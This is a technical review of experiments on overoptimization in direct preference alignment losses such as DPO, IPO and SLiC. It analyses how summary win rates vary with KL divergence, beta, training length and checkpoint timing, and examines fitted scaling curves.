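Tang and colleagues report that even in the region where the KL and the penalty were correlated, the KL varied by an order of magnitude more. They conclude that small changes in the penalty can cause much larger changes in the KL, which could make training unstable. The figures support this only in absolute terms, because the tenfold difference is mostly one of scale. The KL ranged from about 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2, so both grew a hundredfold, and the KL roughly doubled when the penalty doubled.

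The log-ratio of a response is a sum over many tokens, so it should be roughly normally distributed. If so, the penalty would be about twice the KL when averaged over the policy's own responses. On the dataset's responses, it was only about a tenth of the KL, roughly 20 times smaller. This crude estimate suggests that the policy changed far more on the responses it generated than on those it was trained on.

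The other five losses showed much the same pattern when Tang and colleagues pooled the runs across betas. The logistic loss was slightly less stable than most, with somewhat larger swings in KL.

### How the gold-judge runs worked

To measure quality, Tang and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues and used one 11-billion-parameter gold model both to relabel the training pairs and to judge the results. A fall in the win rate therefore can't come from the labeller and the judge having different preferences, as it could with GPT-4 as the judge.

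The policies competed against a "golden policy" that Tang and colleagues had trained with online IPO, a version of IPO in which the policy generates new responses during training and the judge compares them. This is a strong opponent, so a modest win rate doesn't mean poor summaries. Each win rate came from 256 prompts in the training set, so it has a standard error of about three percentage points near 50% and doesn't show how the policies would do on new posts.

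For each loss and each beta, they trained for 20,000 steps at a constant learning rate of either 10⁻⁵ or 3 × 10⁻⁵ and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. The appendix gives the policy's size as 700 million parameters in one place and 110 million in another. Both refer to the "Large" T5X model, which the same group later put at 770 million, so 110 million is probably a mistake.

Tang and colleagues don't state the number of epochs, but their appendix gives a batch size of 32 pairs for the language experiments, which makes 640,000 pairs over a full run. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, count 73,396 training pairs in their version of the Reddit data. If Tang and colleagues used a similar number, each run passed through the data almost nine times, and the first gold-judged checkpoint came near the end of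 the first epoch. Park and colleagues found that ordinary DPO on dialogue reached its highest win rate within a tenth of an epoch, which would have been too early to appear in these results.

### One curve for six losses

For all six losses, the gold win rate rose with KL and then fell. The curves looked alike, with peaks of about the same height at about the same KL. Tang and colleagues note that the exponential loss seemed slightly better than the others but that the difference may not be significant. With 256 prompts per checkpoint, a difference of two or three points between losses could easily go unnoticed.

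DPO reached as good a peak as IPO, possibly under conditions expected to favour IPO. In its later work, the group always labelled as preferred whichever response the gold model favoured. If it did so here too, the labels contained no chance disagreement, and Azar and colleagues expected that such labels would drive DPO's margins to extremes but not IPO's. DPO may well have drifted further than IPO over nine epochs at the same beta, but a suitable beta and stopping point made up for that.

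For each loss, Tang and colleagues also separated the points by beta, whereas the original DPO paper pooled its betas into one frontier. They describe the results for DPO in most detail. At β = 0.01, the policy easily reached a large KL and a degraded win rate. At β = 100, it stayed so close to the starting policy that it had trouble reaching the best win rates. Intermediate betas covered the middle of the curve, and where the ranges of neighbouring betas met, the points joined without a visible step.

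This matches what Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Within limits, a short run with a small beta and a longer run with a larger beta can reach the same KL and should give about the same quality. However, the evidence is a scatter plot. Nobody tested whether runs with different betas had the same win rate at the same KL, and sampling error could hide a moderate difference.

### Median KL against beta

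To compare the strength of the losses, Tang and colleagues took the median KL over training at each beta. Larger betas generally gave a smaller KL, as the theory predicts. At large betas, the squared and truncated squared losses had the lowest KL, the hinge loss was in the middle, and the logistic, exponential and Savage losses had the highest.

IPO therefore restrained the policy more than DPO at the same beta, as the expansion implies. But the exponential loss, which restrains the policy as strongly as IPO near ρ = 0, ended with a KL similar to DPO's. The behaviour of a loss at large margins predicted its KL better than the expansion did. This makes sense for runs of 20,000 steps, which were long enough for the policy to leave the region where the expansion holds.

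At small betas the differences between losses nearly disappeared. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the weak relationship between the penalty and the KL when the policy is far from the reference. There may also be a simpler reason. When βρ is small, all six losses are close to straight lines that differ only in slope. The experiments used the Adafactor optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a steeper slope hardly changes the step size. The six losses would then train the policy in almost the same way.

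The same division would cancel much of the slowdown that a small beta can cause by shrinking the gradient. In these runs, a small beta therefore restrained drift from the reference model less without slowing training much, which made it easier to find that KL rises as beta falls.

### The best beta

The squared and truncated squared losses gave their best win rates at a beta of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. DPO performed best overall near 1 in the breakdown by beta, but the comparison across losses puts it in the group that peaks near 10. These results may differ because DPO performs about equally well over a broad range of beta.

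Tang and colleagues take the order of the losses as confirmation of their theory, because a loss with weaker built-in regularization should need a larger beta. The observed tenfold gap between DPO and IPO fits less well, since the expansion predicts that DPO needs only twice the beta of IPO. But the beta values they mention are all powers of ten, and if they tested no others, they couldn't have distinguished a factor of two from a factor of five.

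They scored each beta by the 90th percentile of its win rates over the course of training, so a beta did well if several of its checkpoints were good. A run with a small beta might reach an equally high peak but pass it before step 2,000, leaving all its later checkpoints on the falling side of the curve. Which beta is best in this experiment therefore depends partly on how well it keeps the policy near the peak for 20,000 steps. A shorter run should favour a smaller beta.

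In a second experiment in the same paper, the best values of beta were lower. Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, compare the summaries with those of the supervised fine-tuned model on 2,000 examples. Almost every loss did best at a beta between 0.1 and 1, and the win rate dropped faster when beta was too large than when it was too small. At a beta of 0.1, the six losses mostly performed similarly.

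They don't explain why the best beta values were about ten times lower than with the gold judge. One possible reason is that the labels came from human raters, who disagree. Disagreement between similar pairs limits the growth of ρ, so beta has to provide less of the restraint. But the judge and the opponent also changed, and either could have moved the optimum.

Gorbatovski and colleagues later tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, searching over both beta and the learning rate. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4o preferred the best DPO model's output in 91.2% of comparisons and the best IPO model's in 91.4%. Newer models therefore also reach similar peaks across losses, at least among losses that depend on the margin between two responses. At 8 billion parameters, losses that score each response separately did worse.

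IPO's best beta was also smaller than DPO's in all four setups tested by Gorbatovski and colleagues. On the Reddit summaries, it was 0.005 for IPO and 0.05 for DPO. They set the IPO target at 1/(2β), so their 0.005 corresponds to 0.01 in the notation used here, a fifth of the DPO value. After the same conversion, DPO's best beta was between 1.5 and 5 times IPO's across the four setups, a range that includes the factor of two from the expansion.

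These beta values are far lower than those of Tang and colleagues. For DPO on Reddit summaries, the value is 0.05, compared with 1 to 10 in the earlier work, at least a twentyfold difference on nominally the same task. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for one epoch at learning rates of 10⁻⁶ or below, while the earlier runs lasted perhaps nine epochs at 10⁻⁵ or above. If beta and training time are partly interchangeable, a much shorter run at a lower learning rate should need a much smaller beta. The models, optimisers, labels and judges also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it does show that a good beta from one training setup can be a poor choice in another.

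### The same rise and fall on four datasets

Summaries are short and the Reddit posts are all of one kind, so the curve might have been specific to that task. In May 2024, Tang, Guo and colleagues also measured quality against KL for ordinary IPO on four public datasets: the Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, its harmlessness conversations, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. Their paper, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, is mainly about the advantage of online training.

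The design was close to the earlier one. For each task, an 11-billion-parameter gold model relabelled the pairs and judged the results, and the policy had 770 million parameters. Because the gold model favoured one position in a pair, the researchers ran it on both orders and used the difference between the two scores. They trained at betas of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, with three learning rates, for 4,000 or 20,000 steps. The main text gives the loss a target margin of β/2, which would make a larger beta weaken the restraint. The appendix has the usual 1/(2β), which matches their description of beta. In the notation used here, the three betas are 0.2, 1 and 2.

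Tang and colleagues estimated the KL per response by sampling one response to each of 256 prompts and applying the kind of low-variance estimator that Amini and colleagues later recommended. They measured the win rate on 2,048 prompts, eight times as many as in February, which reduces the standard error to about one percentage point.

On all four datasets, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Ordinary IPO had a lower peak win rate than online IPO on each of them, with the largest differences on summaries and helpfulness. The decline at high KL is therefore not limited to summarisation, and the larger number of prompts makes sampling error an unlikely explanation. The effect of beta is hard to isolate in these curves because Tang and colleagues pooled the results from all the betas, learning rates and run lengths, and any of the three could have produced a high-KL point.

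They then repeated the comparison with a policy of 3 billion parameters. Its win rate peaked higher than that of the 770-million-parameter policy, but at a similar KL, and still declined beyond the peak. Each policy started from its own supervised fine-tuned model, so equal KL values don't mean equal changes in behaviour. The KL estimates for the larger policy came from only 32 prompts, so the position of its peak is less certain than the peak's existence.

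## DPO, IPO and SLiC on Reddit summaries: quality against KL for seven betas

Tang and colleagues went through their training pairs perhaps nine times in their first sweep, so repetition could have caused part of the decline in win rates. Later in 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained DPO, IPO and SLiC policies on each pair only once. They used three sizes of the same model family, which also let them check whether a larger model has a lower KL divergence at the same beta.

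### Sixty-three runs of one epoch

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. They then trained each model on 92,000 preference pairs with each of the three losses at each of seven values of beta, which makes 63 combinations of model size, loss and beta.

The experiments reused the code and most settings of the original DPO paper. Each update used 128 pairs, so an epoch took about 720 updates. The learning rate rose to its full value of 5 × 10⁻⁷ over the first 150 updates. Tang and colleagues used a learning rate at least 20 times as high and processed about seven times as many pairs.

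The optimiser, RMSProp, rescales its updates much as Adafactor did in Tang and colleagues' runs, so a small beta should hardly slow the drift. Runs with different betas should therefore be similar at first and differ only once the margins are large enough for the losses to flatten.

For every evaluation, the researchers sampled summaries for 256 held-out posts at temperature 1, which leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged, so the win rate and the measured KL describe the same distribution. They defined the KL over whole responses. The gold judge, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, compared each summary with the one in the dataset. The researchers randomised the order of the two summaries because such judges tend to favour one position.

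### How far chance can move a win rate

With 256 prompts, as in Tang and colleagues' first sweep, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/256), or about 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points. The interval for the difference between two runs is nearly ±9 points, or somewhat less in practice because every run answers the same prompts.

With errors of this size, seven runs that all had a true win rate of 50% would still show a gap of more than 8 percentage points, on average, between the best and the worst. The best run would fall at one of the five middle betas five times out of seven, and the curve would then appear to have a hump. A small hump for one loss and one model size is therefore weak evidence of a real peak, but chance is much less likely to produce the same shape for several losses and sizes.

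Training itself adds more variation, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues didn't measure how much. They ran each configuration once and gave no error bars. In the checklist NeurIPS requires, they explain that they used their limited computing budget to cover more configurations.

The KL estimates are probably more precise than the win rates. If the log-ratios of sampled responses are roughly normal, their standard deviation is √(2 · KL), which is 6 nats at a KL of 18. Averaging over 256 responses reduces the error to about 0.4 nats, though differences between prompts would add to it.

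### A hump for every loss, with one exception

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that with all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. The policy saw each pair only once, so repeated exposure to the same labels can't explain the decline.

They also report that the KL at the end of training clearly depended on beta under every loss, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' median KLs and with the theory. They report only the direction of this effect, with no correlation or estimate of how many nats halving beta adds.

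With all three losses, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger models at the same beta, and its win rates were lower and began to decline almost at once. A developer who tuned beta on the small model and reused it on a larger one would therefore have got much lower KL than expected.

The losses reward the same margins at every size, so the reason a smaller model drifts further is unclear. One possibility is that a small model can't separate good summaries from bad ones by their content and relies on cruder changes that affect everything it writes. The regression on length fits this idea, because length mattered most in the 1-billion-parameter model. However, all three sizes used the same learning rate, which may have been too high for the smallest.

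The win rates are also hard to compare across sizes because each model started from its own fine-tuned reference. A small model that starts with worse summaries will have a lower curve even if preference training helps it just as much.

The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, saw quality decline with IPO at both 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Their runs mostly lasted longer and used higher learning rates, so the difference may be due to how far the policies moved from the reference model.

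Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later trained Gemma2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, on the Anthropic-HH dialogues with DPO and SLiC at several betas, and again plotted GPT-4 win rates against KL. They report the same decline, so it isn't peculiar to Pythia or to Reddit summaries. They left out IPO, for which the decline was weakest, but Tang and colleagues had found the decline with IPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations.

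### IPO at the same beta is a stricter setting

DPO and SLiC performed similarly in the Pythia runs, while IPO generally ended at a lower KL for the same beta and seemed less prone to overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues connect this to Azar and colleagues' argument that DPO doesn't enforce its KL constraint effectively. But the same beta doesn't restrain the policy equally across methods, even outside the region near ρ = 0 that Tang and colleagues' expansion describes.

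Suppose many labellers compare two responses, and some share of them prefer the better one. Each loss, averaged over all the labels, is smallest at a particular margin ρ. For DPO, βρ at that margin is the log odds that a labeller prefers the better response. For IPO, βρ is the share who prefer that response minus the share who don't. For SLiC, βρ is 1 whenever a majority prefers that response. The table gives the resulting margins at β = 0.1.

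| Share preferring the better response | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 73% | 10 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 22 | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 46 | 9.8 | 10 |

IPO has the smallest target margin in every row. To match IPO's margins at β = 0.1, DPO would need a beta between 0.2 and 0.3 for the first three rows and nearly 0.5 for the last. The formulas therefore predict lower KL for IPO at equal beta, even if both losses give the same quality at the same KL. If the code used the halved target that Azar and colleagues derived, IPO's target margins were even smaller. A run of 720 updates may stop well short of all these margins, so the table predicts the direction of the difference in KL but not its size.

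Testing whether IPO is less prone to overoptimization than DPO requires comparing their win rates at equal KL. If IPO's win rates were higher, the loss itself would be better. If the two curves of win rate against KL coincide, IPO's seven runs just covered more of the rising side and less of the falling side. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues don't report this comparison. The second explanation fits their largest model, where IPO kept KL under tighter control and its win rate didn't decline. It also fits Tang and colleagues' sweep over a much wider range of betas, in which IPO and DPO reached about the same peak quality at about the same KL.

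IPO may still have a real advantage. It gives every pair a finite target, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier work on imitation learning and preference-based reinforcement learning in which a fixed margin made training more stable. But SLiC also has a finite target, and it behaved like DPO. For the finite-target argument to hold, the advantage would have to come from IPO pulling back pairs that overshoot the target, since SLiC only stops pushing them. The Pythia runs didn't test this separately.

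### Fitting the curve

Gao and colleagues had fitted their reinforcement learning results with the formula

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues replaced R with the GPT-4 win rate and fitted a and b to the DPO, IPO and SLiC runs. They call the coefficient b β, but it is unrelated to the beta in the losses.

To find the peak, take the slope of the curve, a − b log d − b, and set it to zero. This gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak lies at

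d* = exp(a/b − 1),

which is a KL of exp(2a/b − 2). Putting d* back into the formula gives a height of b · d*. With a = 0.25 and b = 0.1, for example, the peak is at a KL of 20 nats and a win rate of 45%. Because a/b sits in an exponent, small errors in the coefficients move the peak a long way. Raising a by a tenth, to 0.275, moves it from 20 nats to 33.

Every curve in this family has the same shape after rescaling. If u is the distance d divided by its value at the peak, the height relative to the peak is u(1 − log u). The curve is at 95% of its maximum at half the peak's KL and at 92% at twice the peak's KL. For a peak win rate of 60%, those are losses of about 3 and 5 points, or roughly one to one and a half standard errors. A handful of runs with 256 prompts each therefore can't reliably locate the best KL within a factor of two.

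Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared the formula with a quadratic function of the KL. The formula's root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical distance between the curve and the points, was half the quadratic's. But a quadratic function of d, the square root of the KL, did about as well as the formula, so the improvement must come mostly from using the square root, and the logarithm adds little.

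The square root may help because a win rate that changes in proportion to small shifts in the policy rises with the square root of the KL, steeply at first. For example, if a policy moves from choosing between two responses at 50:50 to 51:49, the KL is 0.0002 nats. At 52:48 it is 0.0008 nats, so doubling the shift quadruples the KL. A quadratic in the KL doesn't start as steeply, and it has to fall after its peak at the same rate it rose.

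The two better fits are tied, and one of them, the quadratic in d, has the same form as d(a − bd), the formula Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling. The win rates of directly aligned models therefore can't distinguish the reinforcement learning formula from the best-of-n one. Beyond the data, the two formulas give very different predictions. At four times the peak's KL, the reinforcement learning formula, which contains the logarithm, still gives 61% of its maximum, while the best-of-n formula has fallen back to zero.

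### A curve through zero and a start above zero

At d = 0 the formula gives R = 0. This is harmless for a gold reward, because a reward scale has no natural zero and researchers can measure the score relative to the starting model. But the true curve for win rate starts well above zero, because the supervised fine-tuned model already beats some of the dataset's summaries before preference training begins.

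The obvious remedy is to subtract the starting win rate or add it as a third coefficient. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues mention neither and give the original formula. That formula can still fit the data if no run lies very close to the reference. With the coefficients from the example above, the curve climbs from zero to 25% within the first nat and takes another 19 nats to gain the remaining 20 points. If the starting model wins a quarter of its comparisons, the curve is wrong only within that first nat, and points at higher KL can lie close to it.

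In such a fit, a and b reflect the starting win rate as well as the effect of training, so they cannot be compared with the coefficients that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold rewards, or between models that start at different win rates. The formula returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL at the peak. For a reward measured from the start of training, zero means that training has gained nothing, but for a raw win rate it would mean losing every comparison. The fitted curve is best read as a summary of the range that the runs covered.

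### What a theory from 2026 can explain

Gao and colleagues suspected that such simple formulas fit well for deeper theoretical reasons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives the rise with the square root of the KL and adds a limit that depends on the amount of preference data.

Their model is a selection problem. Each possible response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. A starting policy chooses among them without knowing the rewards. A trained policy has seen M pairwise comparisons and may move away from the starting policy by a KL of at most K. The average reward it can gain is then at most

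σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K follows from a general inequality. For any positive number t, the gain can't exceed K/t + tσ²/2. The first term comes from the drift, and the second from the spread of rewards under the starting policy. The sum is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The part with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response. So at best, the policy picks the highest-reward response among about 2pM random draws, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. With 92,000 pairs and every response relevant to every prompt, log(1 + 2pM) is about 12 nats, and doubling the data would add only about 0.7 nats.

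Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of the limit. They recommend letting the budget K grow with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes data and a larger K risks overoptimization.

Their experiments support the dependence on data. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on subsets of different sizes. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The first two fits did not differ significantly, and they are hard to tell apart because √(log M) rises by only 40% when M grows from 600 to 300,000.

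The theory explains why quality rises and then levels off, but not why it later falls. The upper limit stops rising once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM). In the construction that nearly reaches this limit, the proxy gives every response its expected true reward given the comparisons. Maximising that proxy also maximises the expected true reward, so a larger KL budget can never reduce it. A decline requires a proxy with systematic errors, which the theory does not model.

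The upper limit makes no assumption about how a policy uses its comparisons, so it would cover a policy trained with an offline loss such as DPO if the task met the other conditions. The assumption that rewards are independent is a serious obstacle, because it implies that a policy can learn nothing about a response missing from the dataset. A DPO policy almost always writes new summaries, and it improves because what it learned from old ones carries over. 12 nats is therefore not a safe KL limit for the Pythia runs.

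The part with K requires fewer assumptions. It holds for any training method, as long as the rewards of the starting policy's responses have no heavier tails than a normal distribution. A single comparison scores either 0 or 1, so for a win rate the limit becomes √(K/2). A gain of 10 percentage points therefore requires at least 0.02 nats per response, and a gain of 50 points requires at least 0.5 nats. For policies that drift by several nats, the limit exceeds 100 points and no longer constrains the win rate.

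Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n sampling and reweighting sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy rewards. They cite the Pythia study for the rise and fall in quality under direct alignment and leave policy training to future work. Their theory gives a reason to plot quality against √KL, but so far it can't predict where a DPO, IPO or SLiC policy will peak.

### Loss and accuracy as predictors

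Generating and judging summaries is expensive, so it would be convenient to identify the best policy from the training statistics. One candidate is the accuracy of the implicit reward, which is the share of pairs in which the policy's learned reward ranks the preferred response higher, or equivalently, in which the margin ρ is positive. Another is the loss.

Neither accuracy nor loss predicted win rate well. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found little or no correlation between accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO they found a weak positive correlation, but it disappeared among policies of the same size. It came entirely from the larger models, which both ranked the pairs better and wrote better summaries. The results for loss were similar, whereas in pretraining and instruction tuning a lower loss usually goes with a better model.

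This is partly because accuracy ignores the size of the margins. A pair with ρ = 1 and a pair with ρ = 100 both count as correct, although the policy may have drifted much further in the second case. The loss does depend on size, but only through βρ. The DPO loss is 0.31 both for a pair with ρ = 10 at β = 0.1 and for a pair with ρ = 100 at β = 0.01. Comparing losses across betas therefore hides the differences in drift that are associated with good and bad win rates.

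A hump-shaped relationship can also produce a correlation near zero. If the win rate rises and then falls as accuracy improves, the two halves cancel. The missing correlation does mean that the policy with the best accuracy or the lowest loss may not write the best summaries, but because the win rates are also noisy, it doesn't prove that accuracy contains no information about summary quality.

A third statistic, the probability that the policy gives to the preferred responses, behaved more like the KL. DPO often lowers this probability during training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues argue that some decrease should be expected, because developers usually fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses, which therefore resemble samples from it. The average log-ratio on these responses is then approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which becomes more negative as the policy moves away from the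 reference.

They measured this average on held-out data and plotted the win rate against the square root of its size. The curve again rose and then fell. They conclude that falling probabilities aren't necessarily a problem and are even necessary for improvement. The plot supports the first claim, since policies improved while the probabilities fell. It can't establish the second, because none of the runs tested whether the win rate would also improve if the probabilities were kept from falling.

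The average log-ratio takes little compute to track, but its value at the peak win rate isn't known in advance. To stop near that peak, a developer still has to sample responses at several checkpoints and judge them.

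## The same runs within one epoch: when KL is spent and when quality peaks

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues evaluated their Pythia runs partway through the epoch and at its end, using the same KL estimate and judge each time.

KL rose almost monotonically during training, but many runs reached their best win rate after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues describe this pattern for all three losses and all three model sizes, but only as a tendency or as true of "most experiments", and they don't say how many runs followed it. The most likely exception is the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO, which showed little or no overoptimization at the end of the epoch.

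The steady rise in KL also affects how the end-of-epoch results can be interpreted. KL would have stopped rising once a policy reached the minimum of its loss. If it was still rising when the epoch ended, the final KL depended on the size of the dataset as well as on beta, and a longer epoch would have given a higher KL at the same beta.

### Which betas peaked early

The paper describes the early-peaking runs in three ways that don't obviously agree. In the main text, they are the runs with "wider KL budgets", which should mean small betas. In the caption for the largest model's plots, they are the runs under "a lower KL constraint". In the appendix caption for the two smaller models, the decline after the first quarter is strongest under "a low KL budget", which would normally mean large betas.

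A lower constraint could mean a weaker one, which would fit the main text. The low budget is harder to explain, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues introduce their seven betas as "representing different KL budgets", so they may have written "low budget" to mean a low beta. They are also inconsistent elsewhere. When they discuss the length penalty, they use "lower KL constraint" for the part of the plot where the measured KL is low.

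Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues kept all three wordings in the NeurIPS 2024 version. None names a value of beta, so we can't be sure which betas they meant, but small ones are much more likely. The runs with small betas ended the epoch with the highest KL, on the falling side of the curve. If win rate depends mainly on KL, those runs must have passed the peak earlier in training. A run with a large beta that ended before the peak would not have declined.

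Nguyen and colleagues later read the paper the same way, taking "budget" to mean the measured KL and summarising the finding as a larger decline at larger budgets. They were interpreting the same results, so their reading adds no independent evidence.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect trouble at small betas. They treat writing a response as a series of choices between tokens, in which the value of a partial response depends on the values of its possible continuations. Suppose the reference gives two continuations equal probability, and the policy's learned reward implies values of 1 and 0 for them. The partial response is then worth

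β · log(½ · exp(1/β) + ½ · exp(0)),

which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. With a very large beta the result approaches the average of the two values, and with a very small one it approaches the higher value. If the higher value is an error about text that the dataset doesn't cover, a small beta carries nearly all of the error back to earlier tokens. They didn't test this mechanism separately in the Pythia runs.

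### Thirty updates after warm-up

The first checkpoint came a quarter of the way through the epoch, after about 180 of roughly 719 updates. The learning rate rose linearly over the first 150, so only the last 30 or so updates before that checkpoint used the full rate.

Adding up the learning rates shows how much training a policy had received by the first checkpoint. The warm-up is equivalent to about 75 updates at the full rate, and the total by the first checkpoint is 105. If the rate stayed constant after warm-up, the whole epoch is equivalent to about 644. The first checkpoint therefore came after 25% of the data but only 16% of the training, and about 70% of that training took place during warm-up.

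An early peak in quality is more surprising because KL near the reference grows with the square of the change in the policy. A policy that moved in a straight line at a speed set by the learning rate would have reached only about 3% of its final KL by the first checkpoint.

The curve that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted to win rate and KL implies a much larger share for runs that peaked at the first checkpoint. On that curve, a policy whose win rate has dropped a fifth below the peak has 2.9 times the KL it had at the peak, so a run that ended there had already reached about a third of its final KL by the first checkpoint. Such a run must have drifted quickly at first, despite the reduced learning rate, and more slowly later. One possible reason is that at the start almost every pair still pushes its margin ρ upwards, and many of these pushes point in similar directions. Later, as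 the policy fits the easy pairs, the remaining updates may partly cancel.

The learning rate may also have contributed to the decline. In runs that peaked at the first checkpoint, the win rate started to fall at about the time the learning rate reached its maximum. If that maximum was too high, a lower rate might have reached the same KL with less loss of quality. Every run used the same schedule, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of KL. Repeating a few runs at half the learning rate and comparing win rates at equal KL would test this explanation.

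### How precisely the checkpoints locate the peak

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues report four evenly spaced intermediate checkpoints and a best result after 25% of the data. These are consistent if the checkpoints fell at each quarter of the epoch, with the fourth at its end. If all four came before the end, the first would have been after 20% of the data, at about update 144, before the warm-up had finished.

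If the win rate rises once and then falls, a best result at the first-quarter checkpoint means that the peak could lie anywhere between the start of training and the second checkpoint, at update 360. If the peak came within a tenth of an epoch, as in Park and colleagues' dialogue run, it fell in roughly the first 72 updates, before the first checkpoint and while the learning rate was still below half its full value.

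Chance also affects which checkpoint looks best. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the true win rate were the same at four checkpoints, the highest and lowest measured values would still differ by about 6 points on average, and the first checkpoint would score highest in one run out of four.

The largest model had 21 runs (three losses at seven betas), so this would produce about five early peaks. Chance would make more than half of the 21 runs peak at the first checkpoint less than 1% of the time. But the caption applies "most" only to runs under a lower KL constraint. If that means nine runs (three betas for each loss), chance would produce five or more early peaks about 5% of the time. The two smaller models show the same tendency, which makes chance less plausible, but without counts we can't say how much less.

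An average over runs would be stronger evidence than a count of peaks. In a single run, the difference between the first and last win rates has a standard error of about 4.4 points. Averaging the difference over nine runs reduces the standard error to about 1.5, so an average decline of 5 points would be clear. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues don't report such an average.

### One curve, two kinds of peak

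Quality peaks over time within a run at one beta. It also peaks across the seven betas when the runs are compared at the end of the epoch. These are different observations, but a single curve linking quality to KL can produce both.

The table below is an example with invented KL values. The win rates come from the fitted formula with the earlier example coefficients (a = 0.25 and b = 0.1), which put the peak win rate of 45% at a KL of 20 nats.

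| Beta | 25% of the data | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 nats, 30% | 3 nats, 34% | 4 nats, 36% | 5 nats, 38% |
| 0.1 | 5 nats, 38% | 10 nats, 43% | 15 nats, 44% | 20 nats, 45% |
| 0.02 | 20 nats, 45% | 40 nats, 41% | 60 nats, 35% | 80 nats, 28% |

At β = 0.02, the win rate peaks at the first checkpoint, after a quarter of the data, and then falls by 17 points. At β = 0.1 and β = 0.5, it rises until the end. At the first checkpoint, 0.02 has the highest win rate of the three, equal to the best that β = 0.1 ever reaches. Someone who saw only the final results could wrongly conclude that 0.02 was a bad setting, because β = 0.1 has the highest win rate by then.

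So the best beta depends on when the runs are compared. Real runs may differ less at the first checkpoint than these do, since runs at different betas should start out alike.

Two humps don't prove that both come from a single curve of win rate against KL, because something other than KL could also change during the epoch, as the learning rate did. If there is a single curve, checkpoints with the same KL should have the same win rate, whatever their beta and stage of training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted the intermediate checkpoints together with the final ones and fitted the same formula, and the hump was still there. They don't report whether early checkpoints lay systematically above or below late ones at equal KL.

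Quality doesn't always decline within an epoch. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces ε-DPO, a variant that raises or lowers beta for individual pairs during training, more often when the parameter ε is larger. In experiments on Llama-3-Instruct, with checkpoints every fifth of an epoch, both the KL and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose faster when ε was larger. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as judge. The win rate was corrected for length, so longer answers are unlikely to explain the improvement.

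The single-curve account predicts this for a policy still on the rising side, where faster drift brings it to the peak sooner. The comparison with the Pythia runs is loose because the reported KL is KL(π_ref ‖ π), the opposite direction from the measured KL used here, and beta wasn't fixed.

### Stopping early or raising beta

A developer whose policy ends the epoch past the quality peak can keep beta and stop sooner, or raise beta and train to the end. If quality depends only on KL, the two remedies should work equally well. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't change the relation between KL and the gold score, which is close to what this predicts. There is no equally direct test for DPO, IPO or SLiC within an epoch.

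Early stopping takes less computation than trying new values of beta, because each new beta needs its own run, while a single run provides several checkpoints to choose from. Stopping after a quarter of the data also uses only a quarter of the training computation. But timing matters more. In the invented table, the run at β = 0.02 loses 4 points between the first and second checkpoints. The run at β = 0.1 stays within 2 points of its best for the whole second half of the epoch, so a developer could stop it almost anywhere in that half.

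Stopping after a quarter of the epoch also leaves about 69,000 of the 92,000 pairs unused. If those pairs contain useful information, a full epoch at a larger beta should give better summaries at the same KL, and the single-curve account would be wrong. The loss from using less data may be small, since in the formula of Aouad and colleagues, using a quarter of the data lowers the limit on the average reward by only about 6%. This is a rough guide because they assume rewards are independent. The Pythia study didn't compare a short run at a small beta with a full epoch at a larger beta at the same KL.

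Raising beta isn't a precise remedy either, because beta determines the optimum of the loss but not how close a run gets to it. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) compares the theoretical win rates of different methods with the ones they reach in practice. DPO performed about as expected with stronger regularization but fell well short with weaker regularization, even though the theoretical optimum is better with weaker regularization.

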